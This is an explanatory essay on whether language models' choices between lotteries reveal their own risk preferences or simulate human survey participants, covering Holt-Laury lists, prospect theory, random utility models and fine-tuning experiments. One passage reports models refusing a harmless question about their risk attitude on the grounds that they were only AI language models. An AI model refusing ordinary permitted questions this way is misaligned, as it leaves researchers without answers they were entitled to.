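# Whether lottery choices measure a language model's own risk preferences or simulate human respondents

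## Lottery questions, risk preferences and how a language model answers them

Economists measure people's attitudes to risk by asking them to choose between lotteries. A lottery is an option that pays stated amounts with stated probabilities, such as a 50% chance of $20 and a 50% chance of nothing. Researchers now ask large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, the same questions and describe the answers in the same terms. In *Decision-Making Behavior Evaluation Framework for LLMs under Uncertain Context*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2024) found that three commercial models of that year were risk averse. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) found that all twelve models they tested were risk averse. But in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) found that most of the newest models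 were close to indifferent to risk.

It is unclear what a language model's answers to lottery questions measure. On the own-disposition view, they reflect stable tendencies of the model itself, which would also appear if someone gave it a budget and let it act. On the simulated-respondent view, they are the model's predictions of what a human participant would say, learned from the human writing in its training data. People who hand financial decisions to a model would prefer the first view to be true, while those who hope to use models in place of survey participants would prefer the second.

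### How a list of choices yields a risk attitude

The expected value of a lottery is its average payoff, with each amount weighted by its probability. A 50% chance of $20 has an expected value of $10. A risk-neutral chooser considers only expected value. A risk-averse chooser prefers a sure amount to a lottery with the same or a somewhat higher expected value, and a risk-seeking chooser prefers a lottery to a sure amount equal to or somewhat higher than the lottery's expected value.

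Much of this research borrows a test from Holt and Laury's *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (2002). Participants saw ten rows and picked one of two lotteries in each. The safe lottery paid $2.00 or $1.60, and the risky one paid $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher payoff was the same for both lotteries within a row, and it rose from 10% in the first row to 100% in the last. Afterwards the experimenters drew one row at random and paid out whichever lottery the participant had picked there.

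| Chance of the higher payoff | Expected value, safe | Expected value, risky | Risk-neutral choice | Choice if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.64 | $0.48 | safe | safe |
| 20% | $1.68 | $0.85 | safe | safe |
| 30% | $1.72 | $1.23 | safe | safe |
| 40% | $1.76 | $1.60 | safe | safe |
| 50% | $1.80 | $1.98 | risky | safe |
| 60% | $1.84 | $2.35 | risky | safe |
| 70% | $1.88 | $2.73 | risky | risky |
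| 80% | $1.92 | $3.10 | risky | risky |
| 90% | $1.96 | $3.48 | risky | risky |
| 100% | $2.00 | $3.85 | risky | risky |

A risk-neutral chooser takes the safe lottery four times and then crosses over. Anyone who holds on to it for longer is giving up expected value to avoid the 10 cents, and the number of extra safe choices shows how much. (Only an extreme risk seeker would take the risky lottery in the first row, and everyone should take it in the last, where it pays $3.85 for certain.)

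To turn the count into a number, economists assume a formula for utility, the worth of an amount of money to the chooser. A common one has *constant relative risk aversion*:

u(x) = x^(1 − r) / (1 − r)

Here x is the amount and r is the coefficient of risk aversion. At r = 0, utility rises in proportion to money. When r is positive, each further dollar is worth less than the one before, so the $3.85 prize compensates less for the risk of getting only 10 cents. At r = 0.5, utility is proportional to the square root of the amount. In the 60% row, the square root averages 0.6 × √2.00 + 0.4 × √1.60, or 1.35, for the safe lottery and 0.6 × √3.85 + 0.4 × √0.10, or 1.30, for the risky one, so the chooser takes the safe lottery. In the 70% row the averages are 1.37 and 1.47, so the chooser switches to the risky lottery after six safe choices. Any r between about 0.41 and 0.68 produces the same six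 safe choices, so the list gives a range for r rather than an exact value. Four safe choices correspond to an r between −0.15 and 0.15.

Constant relative risk aversion makes the strong assumption that multiplying every payoff by the same number leaves choices unchanged. Holt and Laury tested this by raising the payoffs twentyfold. At the small stakes, 66% of choice patterns showed more than four safe choices. When the larger payoffs were hypothetical, the share was 56%, and they found no significant difference in behavior. When they actually paid the larger amounts, the share was 81%. People answering hypothetically failed to anticipate how cautious real payoffs would make them, and a language model's answers to the same list are always hypothetical.

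### Certainty equivalents, losses and long shots

A second method measures the *certainty equivalent*, the sure amount that a person finds exactly as good as a given lottery. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, inferred this amount from the choices of 25 graduate students rather than asking them to name it. They offered each lottery against seven sure sums, then against seven more finely spaced ones, and took the midpoint between the lowest sum the student accepted and the highest the student refused. For a 50% chance of $100, the median certainty equivalent was $36, which is below the expected value of $50 and so indicates risk aversion.

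Mikaelson and colleagues do much the same with models. The gamble is a 50% chance of 20 tokens in a game, the sure amount runs from 5 to 15 tokens, and the model faces each of the eleven pairs 50 times. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, came out at 7.57 tokens. Under the formula above, that corresponds to an r of about 0.29, which Holt and Laury would class as slightly risk averse. The much newer GPT-5.6 came out at 9.49, which the researchers count as risk neutral. (The sure amounts go up in whole tokens, so a chooser who gambles against 9 and takes the sure 10 lands near 9.5.)

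When a gamble can lose money, people's choices also depend on *loss aversion*, which is how heavily a loss counts against an equal gain. Economists write it as the Greek letter lambda. A lambda of 1 means that the two count equally, and 2 means that the loss counts twice as much. Tversky and Kahneman asked students how large the gain in a coin flip had to be for them to accept a possible loss of $100. The median answer was $202. When they fitted their full theory to each student's choices, the median lambda was 2.25. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean lambda of 1.955.

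The human value of lambda, however, depends on which people are sampled. Wang, Camerer and their co-authors ran three representative surveys of the US population with real incentives and found that around half of people will accept gambles that contain a loss and have a negative expected value. Most of the earlier evidence came from laboratory and student samples, and loss aversion was more common among people with high cognitive ability. A model with a lambda near 2 is therefore closer to the published literature than to the average American.

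Loss aversion is one part of *prospect theory*, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose under risk. In this theory people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually where they stand now, and they distort probabilities, giving small ones too much weight and large ones too little. Together these produce a fourfold pattern, which Tversky and Wakker (1995), in *Risk Attitudes and Decision Weights*, illustrate with four of the 1992 lotteries:

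| Lottery | Expected value | Median certainty equivalent | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance to win $100 | $5 | $14 | risk seeking |
| 95% chance to win $100 | $95 | $78 | risk averse |
| 5% chance to lose $100 | −$5 | −$8 | risk averse |
| 95% chance to lose $100 | −$95 | −$84 | risk seeking |

The top row is like a lottery ticket, which people value at more than its average payoff. The third row is like insurance, because people will accept a sure loss of $8 to avoid a risk that costs $5 on average. In the last row, people reject a sure loss of $85 and gamble on losing nothing.

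Studies of models often fit a formula with one parameter for each component of risk preference. Jia and colleagues estimate three: the curvature of utility, lambda, and alpha, which describes how probabilities are distorted. Their formula gives a probability p the weight exp(−(−ln p)^α). At α = 1 the weight equals the probability. At α = 0.6 a 5% chance gets a weight of about 14%, which is roughly the weight the first row of the table implies for someone who values every dollar equally.

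### How a model comes to answer "A"

A language model processes text in units called tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, and draws one token. It then adds that token to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a token with score u is exp(u/τ) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens, where τ is a setting called temperature.

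Buchanan and Foster reduce a risk question to the choice of a single token. They describe two portfolios, one with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, the other with 12% and 20%. They tell the model to reply with only A or B, and end the prompt where the letter should go. Suppose A's score is 1 higher than B's and every other token has a negligible probability. The model then answers A in 73% of calls at temperature 1, in 88% at temperature 0.5, and in almost all of them near zero, although the scores stay the same. Buchanan and Foster prove that one can interpret these scores as utilities, so they consider a model easier to inspect than a person.

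Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the text before the answer letter may already contain both lotteries' expected values. Experimenters also can no longer control the temperature of some models. According to Nette's *Options and Reasoning Effort*, a page of developer documentation, the newest Claude models and OpenAI's models since GPT-5.1 reject a temperature setting with an error, while Gemini ignores it without an error.

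Because each answer is a random draw, researchers ask the same question many times. Jia and colleagues ran their lists 300 times per model and treated every query as if it went to a different human subject. Later evidence counts against this assumption. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to answer A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%. It answered A in all 200 calls. When asked in a single call to describe the distribution, it correctly gave 70 and 30. On some of their targets, the leading answer scored more than 14 above the next, a gap at which the second answer appears about once in a million draws. Producing a 70/30 split from that gap would take a temperature near 17, but the highest permitted value was 2.

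A model's 300 identical answers are not equivalent to the same answer from 300 people, and they do not prove that the model has a firm preference. A model that expected 70% of participants to say A might say A every time.

How badly the draws collapse depends on training. A *base model* is trained only to predict the next piece of text. *Post-training* then turns it into an assistant or a reasoning model, and nearly every system the public uses has been post-trained. Jang and colleagues compared three base models with their post-trained versions, measuring the share of answers that would have to change for the model to match its target distribution. That share averaged 19% to 20% for the base models and 34% to 54% for the post-trained ones.

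*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) found a related split on 59 survey questions about the economy. When models answered as individual participants, the base models matched the real spread of opinion more closely than the post-trained ones. For the largest pair, the error on the same kind of measure was 27% for the base model and 43% for the post-trained model. When the researchers asked directly for the population's distribution, the post-trained model did better, with an error of 19% against 22%. Post-training therefore preserved information about how people answer, even where it weakened the ability to simulate a varied group of respondents. The study used opinion questions and fairly small models, so it does not show whether answers to gambles follow the same pattern.

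In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a base model learns to simulate many different characters because many different people wrote its training text. On their account, post-training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, so chatbot users are talking to something like a character in a story that the model is generating. If that is right, it may be hard to separate risk attitudes that belong to "the model" from those of somebody it is simulating, because the Assistant would be both.

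### Construct, convergent and criterion validity

A test has *construct validity* if it measures the property it is meant to measure. Consistent results are not enough, since a bathroom scale can give the same reading every morning without measuring fitness. Some current models are extremely consistent on gambles. In the runs by Mikaelson and colleagues, the certainty equivalent of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a standard deviation of 0.002 tokens. This consistency rules out noise, but the answers could still reflect a taste for risk, a forecast of what people would choose, or an arithmetic calculation.

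Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, carry the relevant concepts over from a branch of economics that has long worked without correct answers: surveys that ask people what they would pay for something no market sells, such as cleaner rivers. One part of construct validity in their scheme is whether answers move as theory predicts. For gambles, a model that takes a sure 8 tokens over a lottery and then refuses a sure 12 over the same lottery has failed. Another part is *convergent validity*, whether different measures of the same thing agree. A model that looks risk averse on the Holt and Laury list should look risk averse when it prices lotteries too. (Whether people pass this test is a sore point in the human literature.)

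In Alexander and Kling's own experiment, one model gave contradictory answers to two question formats. They had six models advise a household on whether to vote for a water-quality policy at a given yearly tax. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, recommended a yes vote in every first-round draw, at taxes up to and including $3,000 a year. When they asked it for the highest tax worth paying, for a household with a higher income, its median answers ranged from $575 to $1,650. A researcher who used only one format would have published a figure with no sign of this contradiction.

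*Criterion validity* is agreement with a more direct measure, which for stated preferences is usually choices made with real money at stake. This check can't be applied directly to a language model because, as Alexander and Kling put it, "the model never pays." The closest substitute is to compare what a model says about gambles with what it does as an agent, for example when it spends a budget on somebody's behalf. Some human studies don't tie payment to choices either. Tversky and Kahneman paid their students a flat $25 regardless of what they chose. But students can draw on their experience of spending money, and anyone who doubts their answers can rerun the experiment with payments that depend on their choices.

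### What the letter "A" could mean

Suppose a prompt asks a language model to choose between option A, which pays $10 for certain, and option B, which pays $24 with a 50% chance and otherwise nothing. The model answers "A". Option B has an expected value of $12, so choosing the certain $10 is risk averse.

The own-disposition view and the simulated-respondent view both predict that the model will answer A, the sure payment, but for different reasons. An advocate of the own-disposition view takes "you" in the prompt to mean the model itself. Because the prompt assigned the model no character or goal, this advocate treats the answer as its *default choice* and expects whatever made A score higher than B to make cautious options score higher elsewhere. An advocate of the simulated-respondent view says the prompt resembles a page from an economics experiment. In the model's training text, a participant's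 answer follows such a page, and participants mostly choose the sure payment.

Published prompts rarely make clear whether a model should answer with its own risk preferences or simulate a person's. In a typical example from *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026), the model is told "You are a decision maker" and asked how much of $100 to put into an asset that returns double or nothing at even odds. Every possible split has an expected value of $100, so the choice depends on someone's attitude to risk, and the prompt does not specify whose.

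In economics, a preference can be just a summary of choices, so attributing preferences to a model doesn't require a view on whether it is conscious. Jia and colleagues start from this idea, known as revealed preference. A chooser who takes one option when another was available reveals a preference for it, and if the choices are consistent enough, some utility function describes them all. Economists speak of firms' preferences in this sense without supposing that firms feel anything. Buchanan and Foster use "preference" for the default attitude that governs a model's choices when the instruction doesn't specify how to make the trade-off. They treat it as an empirical question whether that default is stable enough to be called a preference.

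Having risk preferences in the thin sense does not decide between the two views, because a model that faithfully imitates a cautious participant also makes consistent, cautious choices that a utility function describes well. On the own-disposition view, the tendency belongs to the model and should also appear in tasks that look nothing like a survey. A model that avoids gambles in lottery questions should then also avoid them when it manages a budget. The simulated-respondent view does not imply this. It implies that the answers should follow human data and should shift when a *persona prompt*, an instruction to answer as a described person, changes who the participant is. Even a close match with human data would not be decisive, because a model trained on human writing could have acquired human caution as its own.

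## The case that the choices show the model's own dispositions

### Why a default can count as a preference

The own-disposition view starts from delegation. A person who asks a language model to invest her savings can't say in advance how it should weigh risk against return in every decision. Buchanan and Foster argue that the model has to fill in what her instructions leave out. If one fund returns more and another is safer, no calculation shows which is better, because that depends on how much risk someone is willing to bear. The model still picks one, and the client lives with the result whether or not she knows what preference produced it. Once many people delegate to the same few models, the models' attitudes also affect whole markets.

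A model can reason well and still lack a preference in this sense. It might answer factual questions correctly but choose fund X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. A trader could then charge a small fee for each swap until the model returned to the fund it started with, and the client would have lost money for nothing. Buchanan and Foster therefore test whether a model's choices are consistent before they estimate what it prefers.

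*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) makes the stronger claim that models have stable "personalities" in their attitudes to risk, and that these differ between architectures and generations. It borrows from psychology the idea of a risk attitude as a lasting trait that holds across different areas of life and governs how a person acts on a perceived danger. For example, two drivers may agree on how icy a road is, but only one of them sets off. Buchanan and Foster's default only has to govern one type of choice, and they say that the preferences they measure may not describe a model outside their portfolio task.

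### Scores as utilities

Buchanan and Foster's proof that token scores can count as utilities rests on the *random utility model*, which economists have used for decades. In such a model, a person's choice depends on a stable utility for each option plus a random disturbance. The economist sees only the choices and has to infer the utilities. A language model's sampling rule has the same structure:

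U_i = u_i + τε_i

Here u_i is again the token's score and τ is the temperature. The noise ε_i is drawn separately for each token from a *Gumbel distribution*, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. The probability that a draw falls below z is exp(−exp(−z)). The sampled token is the one with the highest total U.

Suppose that A has a score of 2 and B a score of 1, and ignore every other token. A wins if B's noise is smaller than A's noise plus 1/τ. For a given ε_A, that happens with probability exp(−exp(−(ε_A + 1/τ))). To average over all values of ε_A, substitute t = exp(−ε_A), which has the density exp(−t):

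P(A) = ∫₀^∞ exp(−t) · exp(−t · exp(−1/τ)) dt = 1 / (1 + exp(−1/τ))

At temperatures 1 and 0.5, this gives the same 73% and 88% as *softmax*, the ordinary sampling formula. The software therefore doesn't need to add Gumbel noise to draw with these probabilities.

Open-weight models appeal to economists because u is visible. Anyone can download and inspect these models' internal numbers, so a researcher can read the scores for A and B from a single run. The randomness comes only from the sampling step, so the researcher doesn't have to guess at the distribution of unobserved moods, as they would with a person. Companies mostly hide the scores of commercial models, so for those Buchanan and Foster use the economist's usual method of asking many times and estimating the utilities from the answers.

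### Six tests of consistency

The equation holds for any set of scores, so it alone doesn't show whether scores from different prompts are consistent with each other. Buchanan and Foster test this on twelve models available in June 2026. Seven are open-weight models from Google, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba, and five are commercial. The method requires a model that answers in one token at a fixed temperature, which rules out many of the newest reasoning models.

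One portfolio *dominates* another if it has a higher expected return and a lower standard deviation. Scores on the six tests run from 0 to 1.

| Test | What a consistent model does | Range across the twelve models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | answers with one of the labels on offer | 0.76 to 1.00 |
| Reflexivity | gives A and B equal probability when both label the same portfolio | 0.00 to 0.84 |
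| Monotonicity | gives a dominating portfolio the higher probability | 1.00 for all |
| Transitivity | prefers X to Z if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z | 0.86 to 1.00 |
| Continuity | passes through indifference as a portfolio improves from worse than another to better | 1.00 for all |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | keeps the odds between two portfolios unchanged when a third, dominated by both, joins them | 0.12 to 0.92 |

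The models do very well on the economic substance of the choices. Their preferences rarely form cycles like the one the trader exploits, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had the most. Their failures come from features that should not affect their choices.

An option's position can affect a model's choice. When both options were the same portfolio, Google's Gemma 4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 put nearly all the probability on one letter. Buchanan and Foster consider this harmless because either letter leads to the same portfolio, but position also affected choices between different portfolios. They showed the seven open-weight models each pair twice, with the positions swapped the second time, and counted how often a model picked the same position both times. That never happened when one portfolio dominated the other. It happened in 14% of pairs where a higher return came with more risk, and in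 42% of pairs that their formula rated as equally good.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, interpret this habit as expressing indifference when the prompt doesn't allow "no preference" as an answer. They asked GPT-4o to choose between $3,000 and a car, and it answered A whichever of the two came first. In either order, it chose the money when they raised the sum to $10,000 and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. Across many models, counting "always A" as a tie made the fitted utilities better at predicting comparisons the researchers had held back. This fits Buchanan and Foster's finding that position matters most when two portfolios are about equally good.

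It doesn't explain why adding a third option shifts the models' choices. Someone choosing between two funds has no reason to reconsider when a third appears that is worse than both. Gemma 4 scored 0.12 on this test. If the odds shifted equally in every case, they would have shifted by a factor of about 15. For Llama 3.1 8B, which had the best score of the twelve models at 0.92, the shift would be about 17%. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their strength is not.

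### How risk averse the twelve models are

To turn choices into a risk attitude, Buchanan and Foster assume that the value of a portfolio is

V = μ − βR, with R = σ² + μ²

where μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in percentage points. A chooser with β = 0 considers only expected return, and a positive β means risk aversion. They further assume that the gap between the scores of A and B equals the gap in V multiplied by a constant, κ. A regression of score gaps on the differences in μ and R then yields β as a ratio, so κ cancels out. Each pair appears in both orders, which removes a constant advantage for one position.

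Suppose portfolio A returns 6% with a standard deviation of 15%, and portfolio B returns 12% with a standard deviation of 40%. R is 261 for A and 1,744 for B, so a chooser takes B if β is below 6/1,483, or about 0.0040. By Buchanan and Foster's estimates, Alibaba's two Qwen models would take B and GPT-4o would take A.

They also repeated the test on the open-weight models with two other wordings. One drops most of the conversational phrasing and lists the numbers compactly. The other keeps full sentences but uses more neutral words, such as "select" instead of "choose".

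| Model | β, main wording | β, compact wording | β, neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.0031 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.0033 | 0.0039 | 0.0021 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.0048 | 0.0050 | 0.0032 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.0079 | 0.0065 | 0.0051 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |
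| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.004 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.004 | – | – |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.004 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.005 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.007 | – | – |

Every estimate is positive, which is the basis for the claim that all twelve models are risk averse. With the main wording, the largest estimate is nearly four times the smallest, and Buchanan and Foster infer from this that a client's portfolio would depend on whose model she asked.

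The other two columns weaken that inference. Ministral is the most risk averse model under the main wording but falls to roughly the level of Gemma 4 under either alternative. A change in layout moves Llama 3.1 8B from second most risk averse to nearly risk neutral. Gemma 4 hardly changes. So some of these models seem to have a definite default level of risk aversion, while for others the wording matters as much as the choice of model.

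Letting models reason first also changes the estimates, in no consistent direction. Buchanan and Foster tested four models this way. The estimate for Ministral fell from 0.0114 to 0.0065, while the one for Gemma 2 rose from 0.0079 to 0.0097. All four models stayed risk averse. The position effect grew in every case, though one might expect reasoning to remove it. Buchanan and Foster say they measure the preference a model has before it reasons. That limit is sensible, but many people now delegate decisions to models that reason.

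### Training a chosen attitude into a model

If a default attitude is a property of the model, changing the model should change it. Buchanan and Foster tested this by *fine-tuning* Llama 3.1 8B, or training the existing model further on a narrow set of examples. They chose a target β, calculated the gap it implied between the scores of A and B for each pair of portfolios, and adjusted the model's weights to reduce the squared difference between the actual and target gaps. They also penalized the model for favoring one position and for reacting to a dominated third option. The longer of the two training runs took about two and a half hours.

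On portfolios outside the training set, the version with a target of 0.0001, almost risk neutral, came out at 0.000087, and the one with a target of 0.0045 came out at 0.00456. By Buchanan and Foster's standard errors, both targets fall just outside the 95% confidence intervals, although the paper says they lie within them. The misses are small in practice. Reflexivity rose from 0.84 to about 0.99 in both versions. The near-neutral version scored 0.95 on the test with the dominated option, better than any of the twelve original models.

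This is good evidence that a language model can have a definite risk attitude, because nothing in the prompt tells the fine-tuned model how cautious to be, and the estimation method recovers a value that the researchers set in advance. It is weaker evidence about ordinary models, which nobody trained to follow a formula for portfolios. The estimates can reveal a trained attitude, but not every estimate necessarily reflects an attitude of the same kind.

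A trained attitude toward risk can also appear outside the choices used in training. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews experiments in which Betley and co-authors fine-tuned models to make risk-seeking decisions. When asked to describe their predisposition in choosing between lotteries, the models said they were risk-seeking. In a follow-up, Wang and co-authors trained only a steering vector, a single set of numbers added to the model's internal activity, and the models still described the attitude correctly. A model that had only memorized which letter to print would have no basis for that description. The training must have changed something more general, although it could be the model's representation of who is speaking.

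### Lotteries over outcomes other than money

Mazeika and colleagues tested preferences over a much wider range of outcomes. They wrote 500 short descriptions, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty or a government shutdown, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. They assigned each outcome a utility with some random variation around it and checked how well these utilities predicted the choices. The fit improved with model size. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

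Some of the options were lotteries. The choices that a model makes between a lottery L and other options give L a utility of its own. The researchers compared it with the average utility of the lottery's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

U(L) = Σ p_i U(o_i)

Decision theorists call this the *expected utility property*. People can satisfy it whether they like or dislike risk. Suppose that someone assigns a utility of 1 to $100, 0 to nothing, and 0.5 to $40. She finds a sure $40 exactly as good as a 50% chance of $100, which is worth $50 on average, so she is risk averse about money even though she satisfies the property. She would violate it if she distorted probabilities, for example by treating a 5% chance as if it were 14%.

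The gap between a lottery's utility and the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by probability, shrank as models became more capable. Mazeika and colleagues found the same when the prompt gave no probabilities and the model had to supply them. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was close to the average utility of a win by each possible Democratic candidate, weighted by their chances.

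This trend fits poorly with the simulated-respondent view. The participants in Tversky and Kahneman's experiments distorted probabilities, so a model that got better at predicting such people should have moved away from expected utility as it grew. But Mazeika and colleagues didn't compare the models' lottery choices with human ones, and a model that simply worked out the averages would show the same trend without preferring anything. All of their models also date from 2024 or earlier.

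The models' internal activity provides further support. A simple linear formula applied to a model's activity while it processes the description of an outcome can predict that outcome's utility. In larger models, these predictions are almost as accurate as utilities fitted directly to the choices. The information behind the choices therefore exists before the model compares two options, as one would expect if the choices reflect a stable evaluation, whether the model's own or that of a simulated person.

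### Safety training and caution

*AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025; first circulated in 2024) makes the most explicit claim that lottery answers reflect the model's own preferences. It studies models' "intrinsic risk preferences" rather than how well they imitate people. It put five tasks to 50 models, 100 times each. One task asks directly whether the model is risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse. Another gives the model $10 and asks how much it will stake on a gamble with a 67% chance of losing the stake and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times the stake. Each dollar staked gains about 15 cents on average, so a risk-neutral chooser would stake all $10. Some models did, and others staked nothing.

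Ouyang and colleagues then multiplied the amounts by 100 to see whether cautious models stayed cautious. The models' ranking was very stable when they divided money between a stock index fund and Treasury bonds, where a model's original rank explained 95% of the variation in its rank at the higher stakes. The ranking was only moderately stable in the $10 gamble (51%) and in a choice among six coin flips of increasing risk (45%).

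Ouyang and colleagues' main finding is that *alignment training*, the part of post-training that teaches a model to be harmless, helpful and honest, reduces the model's appetite for risk. They fine-tuned five models on a standard set of 178 paired answers. One pair consists of a polite refusal to give bomb-making instructions and the instructions themselves. They estimate that a 10% rise in a model's ethics score lowers its appetite for risk by 2% to 8%.

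In the 2024 version, a model based on Mistral could stake any part of $10 on a coin flip that either doubled the stake or lost it. Before the extra training, it staked $6.98 on average. After training on harmlessness alone it staked exactly $5 in all 100 runs, and after training on all three qualities it staked $1.82. Only the last figure looks clearly like caution, because the $5 answers might just have collapsed onto a round number, as happens with other post-trained models. But the model trained on all three qualities also staked less than the original when the researchers told both to be risk-loving.

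If training that never mentions lotteries makes a model more cautious about them, then its answers seem to draw on something broader than remembered survey responses. An advocate of the own-disposition view would call this a general caution that shows in both refusals and gambles. But Ouyang and colleagues tested models available by early 2025, and the rule that more alignment training means more caution doesn't fit most newer ones. These have gone through far more post-training, yet Mikaelson and colleagues found most of them close to indifferent to risk.

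The wording of the direct question raises a different doubt. In the 2024 version, Ouyang and colleagues asked for the model's attitude "as an investor but not a language model Assistant". They added the phrase because models often refused to answer, on the grounds that they were only AI language models. A model that complies is playing an investor, so its answer is poor evidence about a disposition of its own. In the 2025 version, they dropped the phrase and asked, "What is your attitude towards risk?"

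### Whose utility the scores measure

The same doubt applies to the random utility equation. Suppose a researcher prompts a model to answer as a retired teacher who once lost her savings in the stock market. The model still computes scores for A and B, and the proof still turns them into utilities plus Gumbel noise. The same is true in a quiz. If the question is which city is the capital of Australia, and A is Canberra and B is Sydney, the gap between the scores becomes a difference in "utility" in favor of Canberra. The equation is true of anything that softmax produces, so it cannot show whose preference an answer expresses, or whether it expresses one at all.

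*Utility Engineering* shows that a model told to answer as someone else can produce utilities that aren't its own, though the experiment had a different purpose. Mazeika and colleagues put lines such as "You are Joe Biden" in front of their questions, had Llama 3.3 70B answer for more than 30 political figures and party averages, and obtained a full set of utilities for each. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of 0.13.

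Buchanan and Foster reply that although the equation can't fail, a model can fail the six tests, because its architecture doesn't guarantee a pass. The scores always put the options within one question in some order, but nothing forces the orders to agree across separate questions, and they nearly always do. This agreement rules out the idea that models pick letters at random or react only to surface features, and it supports describing their choices as a stable trade-off between risk and return.

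It doesn't show whose trade-off that is, because a simulated person with a constant β would also pass. A model that only predicted what most survey participants would choose would pass too, if the participants were all risk averse and differed only in β. For any pair of portfolios, everyone with a β below a certain value would take the riskier one. The majority would therefore always agree with the participant whose β is the median, so the model's predictions would be as free of cycles as that one person's choices. They would also favor dominating portfolios and shift smoothly as a portfolio improved. A pure forecaster would thus pass the tests that the models passed best. The failures aren't clear evidence against forecasting either, since the order of the options also affects human participants.

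An advocate can fall back on the delegation argument and say that it doesn't matter whether the preferences are the model's own. If a model invests a client's money as a cautious survey participant would, the money is invested cautiously, and the client needs to know that. Another experiment by Mazeika and colleagues supports this argument. They had Llama 3.3 70B play groups of citizens with profiles drawn from US census data, and trained the smaller Llama 3.1 8B to give the simulated citizens' answers. The smaller model's agreement with the simulated majority on new questions rose from 73% to 91%. It now follows the simulated citizens by default, with no character in its prompt, so anyone who delegates a decision to it will get preferences that began as a simulation.

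This reply works only if the model has the same attitude to risk in the test as in real assignments. Buchanan and Foster's prompt refers to "your annual financial portfolio", which a language model doesn't have, so it may be answering as somebody who does. A real assignment would describe a client, her money and her plans, and the model might weigh risk differently for her. Buchanan and Foster leave open whether the model would keep its default attitude to risk if given fuller instructions.

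## The case that the model is predicting what a survey participant would say

### What the training objective rewards

If the model is simulating a human respondent, the "annual financial portfolio" in Buchanan and Foster's prompt belongs to an imagined survey participant, and the model writes the answer that person would give.

The argument for this starts with how developers train a base model. At each step in a human text, they penalize it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next. This penalty is the *log loss*. Suppose the training text contains many records of one lottery question, in which 70% of participants answered A, the sure payment, and 30% answered B. A model that gives A the probability q then has an average loss of

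L(q) = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

The loss is 0.69 at q = 0.5, 0.76 at q = 0.9, and 1.39 at q = 0.99. It is lowest, at 0.61, when q = 0.7, which is exactly the share of participants who answered A. This makes the loss a *strictly proper scoring rule*, meaning that a forecaster does best by reporting the true frequencies. The formula does not reward the model for having risk preferences of its own.

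The same holds for any detail in the surrounding text. If a passage says the participants were retired teachers, the loss is lowest when q equals the share among retired teachers. A good base model therefore learns how answers vary with the person and the stakes.

Many researchers write prompts that closely fit this account. The prompt in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) opens with "You are invited to participate in an experiment" and then asks for a choice between option K and option U. In human writing, the text after such an invitation usually comes from a participant.

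### *Homo silicus*

*Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2026) gives the fullest defense of treating language models as simulated human respondents. It describes the models as "implicit computational models of humans" and calls them *Homo silicus*, after *Homo economicus*, the rational chooser of economic theory. An economist gives *Homo economicus* a budget and preferences and works out its choices mathematically. For *Homo silicus*, the economist puts this information in a prompt and runs the model to see what it chooses.

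Horton and his co-authors, who first circulated the paper in 2023, say they use models to learn about people, not to study the models' own behavior. They compare the output to economic theory, which still needs checking against human data. (All three have a financial interest in Expected Parrot, whose software runs such simulations.) If they are right, a risk-aversion estimate from a model is a forecast of human risk aversion and, unlike a measurement of the model's own attitude, is wrong if it doesn't match how people actually choose.

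### Two routes from human choices to a model

Horton and colleagues distinguish two ways human behavior gets into a model. One is the social science literature, which contains theories such as prospect theory and the results of thousands of experiments. The other is everything else people write, such as reviews, negotiations, news and advice to friends. Their oldest example of the second is a line from the Book of Proverbs about a buyer who criticizes the goods and then leaves and boasts about the purchase, which conveys something about bargaining that economists formalized much later.

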